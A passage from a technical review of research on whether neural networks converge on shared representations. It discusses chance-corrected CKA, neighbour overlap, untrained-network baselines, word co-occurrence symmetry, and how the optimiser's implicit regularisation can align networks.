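Depth matters because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs, while two with 40 layers offer 1,600. The more pairs there are, the higher the best score tends to be by chance. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the comparisons are not independent, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Gröger and colleagues confirmed the effect with artificial models made of random numbers. The best CKA score was higher with 128 layers than with two, although the models had no real similarity in either case.

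Their correction is to measure what chance would produce in each comparison. They shuffle the captions, so that the image of a bridge might be paired with the caption of a frog, and apply the same shuffle to every layer of the language model. They then compute the score for all pairs of layers and keep the maximum, exactly as they did with the true captions. Shuffling hundreds of times gives a range of scores for models of the same width and depth whose inputs are unrelated, known as a null distribution. A threshold $\tau$ marks the top 5% of this range, and the corrected score is

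$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 gives a corrected score of 0.2. A raw score below the threshold becomes zero, and a perfect score remains 1. Shuffling before taking the maximum is important because correcting each pair of layers separately and then choosing the best still inflates the scores of deeper networks.

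Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same Wikipedia captions. Before correction, CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores showed no systematic increase with model size. Other measures that use all the distances also lost their trends. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. They found the same contrast between video and language models when the video models were large enough.

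They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. A version of CKA that gives weight only to close pairs showed no alignment after correction, so the distances didn't agree even among nearby inputs.

### Relations or distances

The contrast between local and global agreement may be misleading, because the local measure, nearest-neighbour overlap, depends only on which inputs are close, whereas the global measure, CKA, depends on how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate scope from sensitivity to distance with a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores the exact distances.

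They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, directly or through other inputs. A tree for $n$ inputs has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs of vision and language models scored significantly above zero, and the scores generally rose with model size.

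You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its length agreed in the two models, and made the requirement stricter in steps. At a setting where a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to about 0.4, the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both kept less than 6%. A stricter test can only lower the scores, so the more telling result is that the rise in both scores with model size also faded. On this evidence, the distinction between relations and distances matters more than the one between local and global structure.

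However, a spanning tree may not be a very global measure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because replacing a longer link with a missing one of these would shorten the tree. In the paper's comparison of vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, usually agreed more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this agreement rises with model size. So the models share some structure beyond immediate neighbours, but there is little evidence that it is converging.

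### Whether the correction goes too far

Shi and colleagues also argue that the correction can remove a global trend. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer because it depends on how many directions the activations effectively vary along. When the correction takes the maximum over shuffled data, the threshold tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers with the best real match.

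Suppose a small model's best score is 0.30 and a large model's is 0.36, both at layers where chance would give 0.05. If the correction uses the highest chance level in any layer, and that is 0.20 for the small model and 0.32 for the large one, the corrected scores are about 0.13 and 0.06. The large model then looks less aligned, even though its best score was higher and chance was the same at both models' best layers.

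The table gives the results for four families of language models. Each trend is a rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over vision models, so 1 means CKA always rises with size and −1 means it always falls.

| Language models | Weights | Trend before correction | Trend after correcting the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
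| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed in the families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. It remained in Pythia, where that level grew more slowly than the score. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the models, the correction didn't change the direction of the trend in any family.

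This is a good reason to doubt that the correction has disproved global convergence, but it doesn't establish that global convergence occurs. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results rest on three model sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its direction if they corrected each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it reversed.

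The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues cap unusually large values, then scale each list of activations to the same length. With this preparation, the middle layers of BLOOMZ had a CKA trend of 0.70 and a neighbour trend of 0.84, with the average chance score subtracted. With the scaling but no cap, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. This is only one model family at one depth, but it makes even the rise in neighbour overlap with model size less certain than the finding that the overlap exceeds chance.

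### How fine the agreement is

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. Among 256 photographs, the ten nearest to a given one may have only an animal in common, while among 16,000 they may all show brown dogs on grass. Another paper from 2026, *Back into Plato's Cave* by Koepke and colleagues, found that overlap between vision and language models drops sharply on large collections unless $k$ grows with the collection, and concluded that the shared structure is coarse.

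Shi and colleagues found a similar fall when they increased the collection from 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs and kept $k$ at 10. The median overlap between vision and language models dropped from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the larger collection gave clearer evidence that the agreement wasn't luck. When they set $k$ to a fixed fraction of the collection, the overlap was fairly stable. A vision model and a language model therefore agree moderately well on which 1% of a collection is closest to a photograph, but much less on which ten photographs are closest.

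Models with more in common agree in finer detail. Overlap between different vision models fell more slowly as the collection grew, and overlap between copies of the language model Pythia-410M trained from different seeds hardly fell at all. The copies arrange inputs in much the same way even though most individual neurons don't recur across seeds, as the counts in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M showed.

### Shared attributes with different strengths

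Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of how networks could agree on neighbours but not on distances. They start from the idea that a network represents an input as a sum of directions, one for each of its attributes. In their model, the representation of an input $X$ is

$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X) \odot M(X)\big) + \eta$$

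Here $Z(X)$ is a list of zeros and ones that shows which attributes the input has, such as being an animal or being brown. This list is the same for every network, while the strengths $M(X)$, the attribute directions in $A$ and the error $\eta$ vary between networks. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each entry of $Z$ by the matching entry of $M$.

If the attribute directions are nearly perpendicular and the error is small, the similarity of two inputs comes almost entirely from the attributes they share. A dog and a wolf share many, so their representations are close in every network. But networks might weight colour differently, so the exact distance between a brown dog and a grey wolf can vary from one network to another.

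Bangachev and colleagues tested this in several ways. They trained sparse autoencoders on a range of models, and the resulting features were often more similar across vision and language than the original activations were. Subtracting each model's average activation and rescaling also made the models more similar, as expected if part of the difference is a bias specific to each model. Language models' representations matched those of text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, more closely for common words than for rare ones. The mismatch shrank as word frequency increased, at about the rate at which sampling error shrinks with more data.

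These results fit the account, but they don't show that all the models share one list of attributes. Autoencoders trained on the same model often find different features, so a similar arrangement of inputs is not evidence for the same dictionary of features. The account may also be too simple. If networks differed mainly in how they stretch distances, a single increasing curve from distances in one model to distances in the other would remove much of the mismatch. Shi and colleagues fitted such a curve for vision and language models, and it explained almost nothing beyond what a straight line did. The models differ in which of two pairs of inputs they place further apart, which could be due to differences in the strengths of attributes or in the attributes themselves.

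Bangachev and colleagues also dispute that the effect of width is only an artefact. Wider networks have more room to keep attribute directions perpendicular, which would make their similarities more accurate. In 30 models, the directions found by sparse autoencoders got closer to perpendicular as width increased, but the raw representations did not. The arithmetic of CKA produces chance inflation, but wide networks could also have more in common.

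### What needs explaining

There is good evidence that models agree on which inputs are close together. This agreement is far above chance, even between models that have seen only images and models that have seen only text. Whether models agree on the full geometry is still disputed. Shuffling captions rules out chance as the cause of the neighbour agreement, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. A network that has learned nothing useful could still place two photographs close together because their raw pixels are similar, and the shuffling test would count this as real agreement.

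## Similarity that comes from the data or the untrained architecture

Researchers can estimate how similar networks would be if they had learned nothing by applying their similarity measures to untrained networks or to the raw inputs. Two 2026 papers did this, one for vision and one for language, and their results at first seem to contradict each other.

### Untrained vision networks

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models, all but one of them trained. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects through each model, twelve for each of 1,854 categories. From the activations in the second-to-last layer, they computed a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of photographs, then searched for 50 dimensions that reproduce these similarities. Each dimension is a list of non-negative numbers, one per photograph.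 One dimension might have high numbers for animals, and another for round metal objects. Multiplying two photographs' numbers on each dimension and adding the results gives roughly their similarity.

Dimensions from different models are comparable because they refer to the same photographs. For each pair of models, Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions one to one and measured how well each pair agreed, using the squared cosine of the angle between the two lists. They corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. The universality of dimension $k$ in model $m$ is its average corrected agreement $s$ with its partners in all the other models:

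$$U(m,k) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m' \neq m} s(m,k;m')$$

where $M$ is the number of models. A dimension that recurred perfectly would score 1, although even repeated fits to a single model agreed only to a median of 0.84.

| Where the dimensions come from | What they are compared with | Mean universality |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The 162 models | 0.030 |
| Raw pixels | The 162 models | 0.031 |
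| Untrained networks | The 162 models | 0.047 |
| The 162 models | One another | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | One another | 0.223 |

Noise scores slightly above zero because about one chance match in twenty passes the correction, and the rest count as zero, not as negative numbers. The pixel dimensions come from the 50 directions along which the raw pixels vary most, and they score no higher than noise. Trained models are therefore not similar merely because they all reproduce the strongest patterns in the pixels.

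The untrained networks covered 79 architectures. They had little in common with the trained models and mostly lacked the particular dimensions that those models share, which points to learning. But the untrained networks were about as similar to one another as the trained models were, so a universality of 0.2 is not evidence of learning on its own.

Mahner and colleagues tried to predict each of those dimensions from a language model's representations of the object categories' names. Dimensions that were easier to predict this way tended to be more universal, with a correlation of 0.62. They also tried simple image statistics, such as brightness, contrast and edges, and the first-layer features of an untrained network, but how well these predicted a dimension was practically unrelated to its universality. The dimensions that recur most in trained models thus tend to group photographs by the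 kind of object they show, and neither the pixel statistics nor a random first layer can account for this.

This applies to the second-to-last layer, where Mahner and colleagues measured the untrained baseline. Trained models agreed more in earlier layers, with an average universality of 0.377 near the input, but without an untrained baseline at that depth, we can't tell how much of the extra agreement comes from learning.

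### Untrained language models

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that training made language models less alike. They gave 14 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and compared the activations at the last token of each problem. The average CKA between models was 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random weights. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also lower for trained models (0.435) than for untrained ones (0.592). Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture.

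The CKA scores are hard to interpret because, by the estimate in the previous section, two unrelated networks with 2,000 neurons each would score about 0.7 on 800 inputs even if their activations were random numbers. But chance would produce a neighbour overlap of only about 1%, so the untrained models really do tend to place the same problems close together.

There is a simple way this could happen. An untrained language model assigns each token a random list of numbers. Its attention heads also have random weights, which seldom favour one earlier token strongly over another, so they average over the text fairly evenly. The activation at the end of a text is then close to an average of its tokens' random lists. Long random lists are nearly perpendicular to each other, so only the tokens that two texts have in common contribute much to their similarity:

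$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle \approx c \sum_{w} p_a(w)\, p_b(w)$$

Here $p_a(w)$ is the share of text $a$ made up of token $w$, and $c$ is a constant. The similarities depend on the tokens and not on the random weights, so every untrained model would produce roughly the same table of similarities.

Real models have many more layers, and Usama and Chang did not test this explanation on untrained models. They do suggest that a similar effect makes trained models more alike on difficult problems. When a model's attention is spread over the whole text, the information it collects depends little on its particular weights.

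The explanation would also account for Usama and Chang's finding that CKA between trained models was zero in the embedding layer, where tokens have not yet exchanged any information. They take this as a sign that similarity emerges through learned transformations, but their results from untrained models suggest that mixing the tokens is enough to produce it, even with random weights.

The average for trained models may also hide a difference between layers. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict from the activations whether the answer would be correct. CKA between trained models was 0.875 before that point, almost the same as the untrained average, and 0.274 after it. The paper does not specify which layers the figure of 0.612 covers, but if it covers all of them, training may have reduced similarity only in the later layers.

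### Why the two baselines seem to disagree

Most of the conflict comes from comparing different pairs of networks. The score of 0.047 in vision is for untrained networks against trained ones, whereas the score of 0.864 in language is for untrained networks against each other. When Mahner and colleagues compared untrained vision networks with each other, they too found at least as much agreement as among trained models.

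Usama and Chang don't report how similar untrained language models are to trained ones. That comparison would help test their argument that the similarity between trained models is what remains of a shared starting point, together with the effect of shared data. If most of the similarity were left over from the architecture, trained models should still resemble untrained ones. In vision they hardly do, so training seems to have replaced one set of shared dimensions with another. Language models may behave differently, but similarity could fall from 0.864 to 0.612 in either case.

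The fall in similarity doesn't show that training creates few shared features either, because training could create many and still lower the overall similarity by creating more differences. Untrained models differ only in their design, token vocabulary and random initial weights. Trained models also differ in the text they learned from and how their developers fine-tuned them.

The measures also affect the size of the scores. CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, so a few strong shared patterns can produce a high score. Mahner and colleagues count all 50 dimensions equally and require each to have its own match, which is a much stricter test, so 0.864 and 0.223 can't be compared directly. The difference in measures probably doesn't explain the apparent reversal, though, because CKA and universality ranked the vision models in much the same order, with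 a correlation of 0.89.

Architecture and type of input probably matter too. All the language models are transformers, while the vision models include convolutional networks, transformers and other designs, so the language models have more in common before training. Words also carry more usable information than pixels. Two questions about planets are likely to share the word "planet", and even a random network can preserve that overlap, but two photographs of dogs may have hardly any matching pixels. An untrained language model could therefore group texts partly by subject, and training might keep some of that grouping.

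*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can find readable features in transformers with random weights. The input text may partly explain this, because a passage contains only a few of the many words in a language. If a random network roughly preserves this pattern, an autoencoder can recover features for individual words even though the network was never trained. The paper recommends measuring how abstract features are, since a feature for a single word can come straight from the input.

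### Edges from photographs

Data can also determine a feature through learning, without any labels or any task beyond describing the data. The classic demonstration is by Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*. They described each small patch $I$ of a photograph as a sum of patterns $\phi_i$, each multiplied by an amount $a_i$, and adjusted the patterns to minimise

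$$E = \sum_{x}\Big(I(x) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term measures the pixel-by-pixel error in rebuilding the patch. The second penalizes the amounts, which favours descriptions that use only a few patterns. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to a network's activations.

The patterns that emerged were short edges and stripes, each at a particular place, angle and width. They resemble the patterns that certain cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to, as well as the first-layer filters of image networks. Edges suit this objective because an object's outline changes the brightness of many pixels together, so one edge pattern can account for all those changes with a single number.

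This result depends on the requirement of sparseness as well as on the photographs. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives broad waves across the whole patch when applied to the same photographs. Most image networks have no sparseness requirement in their loss. Sparse coding shows that edges give a sparse description of photographs, but it doesn't explain why a network trained only to name objects should learn such a description. Chowers and Weiss's results with frozen random filters suggest that learning one isn't always necessary.

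The waves arise because the correlation between two pixels in a photograph depends mostly on how far apart they are, and hardly at all on where they are in the patch. A similar regularity in text produces one of the best-known shapes inside language models.

### How word counts produce a circle of months

In many language models, the activations for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived this circle from the text. They started with word embedding models, which are simple models that learn a vector (a list of numbers) for each word purely from how often pairs of words appear near each other. For words $i$ and $j$, they defined

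$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words appear near each other and $P_i$ is the overall frequency of word $i$. The expression on the right is, apart from a constant, the same as the shared kernel in Huh and colleagues' idealised world. Earlier work had shown that training arranges the word vectors so that their inner products match the table $M$ as closely as the length of the vectors allows.

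The derivation relies on a symmetry in this table. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. January and February, for example, appear together about as often as November and December. Each month's row in the table is therefore roughly a copy of the previous month's, shifted by one place.

An invented example with four seasons shows why the result is a circle. The table has 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. We can get vectors with these inner products by placing the seasons in order at the north, east, south and west points of a circle with radius $\sqrt{0.5}$ and giving all four a third coordinate of $\sqrt{0.5}$. The inner product is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for a season with itself, 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 for neighbours and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for opposites. Any other set of vectors that matches the table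 is a rotated or mirrored copy of this one, so its points also lie on a circle.

With twelve months, the general solution is a set of waves. If we shift a wave by one month, we get another wave of the same frequency, so waves are the natural components of a table that stays the same under such shifts. After subtracting the average of all the months, the vector for month $t$ is proportional to

$$\left[a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi t}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi t}{12},\; \dots\right]$$

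The first two entries trace a circle once a year, and the next two go round twice. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the time between months. For a large number of equally spaced items, this gives

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the distance over which the fall-off happens, measured in half-years. The slowest wave has the largest amplitude, so a plot of the two strongest directions shows a circle, while the faster waves add ripples in other directions.

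Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model. They also found the open curve that the same reasoning predicts for historical years, which don't wrap around. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to any symmetry of co-occurrence. In Bach's chorales, how often two chords occur together stays roughly the same if every note moves by the same interval or if the chords are turned upside down. This symmetry captured about 82% of the structure in the chord counts, and a model trained to fill in missing chords had the geometry that the symmetry predicts.

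The months don't need to appear together to form a circle. When Karkada and colleagues removed all month-to-month entries from the table, the months, excluding May, still formed a circle in the right order, because other words carry information about the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of such words was enough to reconstruct the order of the months, but number words were not.

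The mathematical results cover only word embedding models. Large language models also use context. When the surrounding text made clear that "May" meant the month, the models' representations of the months formed a more circular arrangement from layer to layer. Word counts alone don't explain how a model uses context this way.

### A feature can come from the data and still be useful

By the definition used here, the circle of months comes from selection for function, even though the text determines its shape. A word embedding model lowers its loss by matching the table of co-occurrences, so the data determines which arrangement of the months gives the lowest loss. If the model's vectors have enough dimensions to match the table exactly, any arrangement with different inner products would raise the loss.

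The experiment with the missing entries is a mixed case. With a separate dimension for every word in the vocabulary, the model could reproduce the altered table exactly, without a circle of months. Karkada and colleagues used 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, so their model has to concentrate on patterns that many words share, such as the seasons. The circle lowers the loss by helping the model account for words like "ski" and "beach", but it remains among the months only because the model has too few dimensions to reproduce the table exactly.

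A feature may also acquire a use after it forms. Karkada and colleagues point to evidence that language models use circular representations for questions such as which month comes five months after November. They also cite work showing that language models learn simple statistics about pairs of tokens before more complicated patterns. The circle could therefore form because of word counts and only later help with calendar arithmetic, although the experiments on months don't establish this order. (Number tokens, whose frequencies in text have their own regularities, raise the same problem.)

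The resemblance between artificial networks and brains is also ambiguous. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner (2025) found that image networks with different architectures and tasks share a set of dimensions, and that these match activity in the human visual system better than the networks' other dimensions do. Mahner and colleagues found that models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques and human judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out. Brains and artificial networks have different architectures and learn differently, so the visual world is a plausible common cause of the match. But brains also have to recognise objects, so a shared function would explain it too.

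Usama and Chang found that models were more alike on problems most of them failed than on problems most of them solved. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. This is more direct evidence against usefulness as the only cause of similarity, because models that became alike by finding the same good solution should be most alike on problems they solve. Mathematics was the exception, at 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

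Mahner and colleagues compared 25 networks of one design, each trained on a different visual task with the same images. Those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and the one trained to remove noise from pictures had the least. The data can't explain this difference, so the task must affect which dimensions a network develops. However, many of the other models in the comparison had also learned to recognise objects. The network trained to remove noise may have scored low because so few of the others had a similar task.

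## How the optimiser chooses among equally good solutions

The data and the task can narrow down what a network learns without fully determining it. The hidden activations in Braun and colleagues' linear networks could take almost any shape without changing the output, so something other than the loss must determine that shape. One candidate is the optimiser, which may tend to reach some solutions rather than others even when the loss does not distinguish between them. This tendency is called implicit regularisation.

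Training may favour some equally good solutions over others for several reasons. In classification, for example, gradient descent tends towards solutions that separate the classes by a wide margin. Some solutions may also turn up often because they fill more of the space of weights. The bias that bears most directly on shared representations comes from the size and randomness of the optimiser's steps.

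### An idealised pair of networks

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove that this preference can make two different networks agree completely. Their proof concerns what they call an embedded deep linear network, whose output is

$$f(x) = M^O\, W_D \cdots W_2 W_1\, M^I x$$

Training adjusts the weight matrices $W_1$ to $W_D$. The matrices $M^I$ and $M^O$ stay fixed and stand in for the layers that would come before and after in a larger network. The network has no non-linear functions, so it multiplies its input by a single matrix. Learning is still complicated because the effect of each weight depends on the weights in the other layers.

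Two of these networks, A and B, learn from different views of the same examples. Network A receives $Z_A x$ and network B receives $Z_B x$, where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ can be any invertible matrices. This is a crude model of a photograph and a caption that carry the same information in different forms. Both must predict the same labels, $y = Vx + \epsilon$, where $V$ is the true rule and $\epsilon$ is unpredictable noise. The networks may differ in depth, width, starting weights and fixed matrices.

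A hidden layer of A is aligned with a hidden layer of B if, for every pair of inputs,

$$c\; h_A(x_1)\cdot h_A(x_2) = h_B(x_1)\cdot h_B(x_2)$$

with the same constant $c$ throughout. The two layers then have the same kernel apart from scale, which is the strictest form of the Platonic representation hypothesis.

A low loss doesn't guarantee alignment. In networks like Braun and colleagues', an invertible matrix can transform the hidden activations without changing the output. This changes the inner products between those activations unless the matrix only rotates, reflects or rescales them all equally. Almost all invertible matrices do more than that, so almost all of the lowest-loss solutions are unaligned.

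### What finite steps add to the loss

If the optimiser's steps were infinitely small, the weights would follow the slope of the average loss exactly. A real step goes some distance in the direction that was steepest at its start, although the slope changes along the way, and in stochastic gradient descent that direction also depends on which examples happen to be in the batch. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, build on earlier work showing that, to a first approximation, these real steps have the same effect as infinitely small steps on a slightly different loss:

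$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(\theta, x)] + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \ell(\theta, x)\|^2$$

Here $\ell(\theta, x)$ is the loss on one example, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The extra term is the expected squared gradient norm, which means adding up the squares of the slopes for all the weights and averaging over examples. (With batches, the gradient inside the norm is the batch's average.)

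When the average loss is at its minimum, the slopes for the different examples average to zero. The individual slopes aren't zero, because the labels contain noise, so different examples pull the weights in different directions. The extra term measures how strong these pulls are, so adding it to the loss favours weights where they are weaker.

A small network shows how this creates a preference. Suppose it has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, with no fixed matrices, and has to copy its input. The inputs and the label noise are all independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the weights be

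$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} a & 0 \\ 0 & b \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1/a & 0 \\ 0 & 1/b \end{pmatrix}$$

For any nonzero $a$ and $b$, $W_2 W_1$ is the identity matrix, so the network copies its input. The loss is always 2, the total variance of the noise in the two labels. But the hidden activations, $(a x_1, b x_2)$, depend on $a$ and $b$.

Since the only remaining error is the noise, the squared slopes for the two layers average

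$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}\ell\|^2 = 4\;\mathbb{E}\,\|W_2^{\top}\epsilon\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 = 8\left(\frac{1}{a^2}+\frac{1}{b^2}\right)$$

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_{W_2}\ell\|^2 = 4\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\|W_1x\|^2 = 8\left(a^2+b^2\right)$$

Leaving out the factor $\eta/4$, the extra term is therefore $8(a^2 + b^2 + 1/a^2 + 1/b^2)$. It is 50 at $a = 2, b = 1$ and 32 at $a = b = 1$. Larger values of $a$ increase the slopes in the second layer, smaller values increase those in the first, and the total is lowest when $a$ and $b$ are each 1 or −1. If we allow any matrix for $W_1$, the lowest value is still 32, and only rotations and reflections reach it. The inner products between hidden activations are then the same in every copy of the network, so the optimiser's extra term selects one representation from many that have the same loss.

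### The general result

Ziyin and Chuang's theorem extends this to networks of any depth, provided they are wide enough to represent the rule. If both networks minimise the extra term among the solutions with the lowest loss, every hidden layer of A is aligned with every hidden layer of B.

The proof applies the same balancing argument to each pair of neighbouring layers. Stretching the activations between them and undoing the stretch in the next layer leaves the loss unchanged but increases the slopes in one layer and reduces them in the other. When the extra term is at its minimum, the correlations between a layer's activations match, up to scale, the correlations between the slopes of the loss with respect to those activations. This match and the requirement that the network compute the right rule determine the layer's geometry from the rule $V$, the correlations in the underlying inputs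 $x$ and the correlations in the label noise, all of which both networks share. The fixed matrices and the two views affect only the overall scale.

The optimiser's choice therefore depends on the data. For example, if the noise in the first label of the small network had a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1, the extra term would be lowest with $a$ twice as large as $b$.

This case also helps to separate the optimiser's preference from selection for robustness. With equal noise in both labels, the arrangement the optimiser favours is also the most robust one, meaning that small random changes to the weights raise its loss least. With unequal label noise, the most robust arrangement is still $a = b = 1$, but the extra term favours $a = 2b$. More generally, Ziyin and colleagues prove that when label noise is very uneven, the solution with the smallest extra term can be arbitrarily sensitive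 to changes in the weights.

### What breaks the agreement

Weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises the sum of the squared weights, favours different solutions from those the extra term favours. Suppose network A is the small copying network above, and network B has the same task but receives its first input multiplied by 4. Under the extra term, B's hidden layer still represents both original inputs at the same scale, with activations of about $(1.7x_1, 1.7x_2)$, which is a larger version of A's representation. If B instead minimises the sum of its squared weights, its activations are $(2x_1, x_2)$, because the larger first input needs smaller weights. A's activations under the same rule are $(x_1, x_2)$, so the networks are no longer aligned.

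When both pressures are present, the solution lies between the two. Developers routinely train large models with weight decay, so the theorem doesn't predict that these models will align perfectly.

Changing the labels breaks the agreement too. If B's first label, including its noise, is twice as large as A's, the extra term gives the first input twice the weight of the second in B's hidden layer. This asymmetry between inputs and labels is a useful prediction because the networks' raw inputs would be identical. Ziyin and Chuang note that nobody had yet tested it.

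The proof also requires the errors that remain after training to be independent of the input. Real data often violate this, for instance when some kinds of photograph are harder to classify than others. A large network may also fit every label exactly, leaving no errors. Under the squared-error loss in the proof, the slopes are then zero for every example, so the extra term is zero for every perfect fit and does not distinguish between them.

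The theorem identifies the best solution when the learning rate is close to zero, but it doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent reaches that solution in a reasonable time, or at all. The aligned solution may lie where the loss is very steep, and steps of an ordinary size would then overshoot it.

The most serious limitation is probably that the layers are linear. In the aligned solution, the middle layers only rotate their input, and Ziyin and Chuang acknowledge that these layers do little meaningful computation. A layer near the input can therefore match one near the output. An image network that detects edges early and objects later can't have this property, so the theorem is better read as an example of what an optimiser can do than as a description of such networks.

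### Tests in non-linear networks

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang looked for the same effect in non-linear networks. They trained two six-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and passed one network's images through a random matrix that thoroughly mixed the pixels. Every pair of layers became aligned, in both linear networks and networks that used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Alignment with the raw images was much weaker, so the networks weren't just preserving their input. But tanh is almost a straight line for small values, so the tanh networks may have behaved much like linear ones. They also used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, whereas the theorem assumes plain stochastic gradient descent.

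Their experiments with two-layer networks are a better test of the mechanism. The networks used ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, and were trained to reproduce another network's outputs. Alignment didn't depend on the batch size, as the theory predicts, because larger batches shrink the extra term without moving its minimum. Alignment disappeared under heavy weight decay, as predicted, and its rise during training tracked the fall in the extra term more closely than the fall in the loss. This is fairly good evidence that the mechanism also operates in nonlinear networks, at least small ones.

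The evidence from large models is much weaker. Layers of two vision transformers of different sizes, both trained on ImageNet, had clearly positive CKA scores with each other. But the researchers used only 300 images at a time, so chance may have inflated these scores. Even a real match would be compatible with the other explanations, since both models learned from the same photographs.

### How much the starting weights matter

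With infinitely small steps, there is no extra term, and the final weights depend on the starting weights. In the one-neuron network that learns to multiply by 6, such steps keep $w_2^2 - w_1^2$ constant throughout training. If $w_1$ starts at 0 and $w_2$ at $\sqrt{5}$, the difference is 5, and training ends with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$. If we swap the starting values, training ends with $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 2$. But if both weights start near zero, the difference is also near zero, and both end close to $\sqrt{6}$ or both close to $-\sqrt{6}$. Networks can thus reach similar solutions without noisy steps if their starting weights are small enough.

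Van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, propose that something similar happens in large non-linear networks, whatever their architecture. They divide a network into an encoder, which turns the input into hidden activations, and a decoder, which turns them into the output. Their theory assumes only that both are smooth and flexible enough that the architecture doesn't restrict them much. It follows two inputs whose hidden activations start close together, and treats the encoder and decoder as roughly linear in the small region between them. The architecture enters the theory only through two numbers, the learning speeds of the encoder and decoder, which the researchers fit to each network.

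When the starting weights are small, the theory predicts that the two hidden representations will end up at a distance given by

$$\|h_1 - h_2\|^2 = k\,\|x_1 - x_2\|\,\|y_1 - y_2\|$$

where $k$ depends only on the two learning speeds. Inputs with the same correct output should therefore merge. The reason is that when the network already gets one of them right, moving the other's representation towards it is a quick way of correcting the second output as well. When the starting weights are large, the representations begin far apart, the decoder can correct each output separately, and the random arrangement from the start largely survives.

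Van Rossem and Saxe trained networks with different connections and non-linear functions on two examples. After they fitted the two speeds, the theory matched how the hidden distance, the difference in outputs and the alignment with the correct outputs changed during training.

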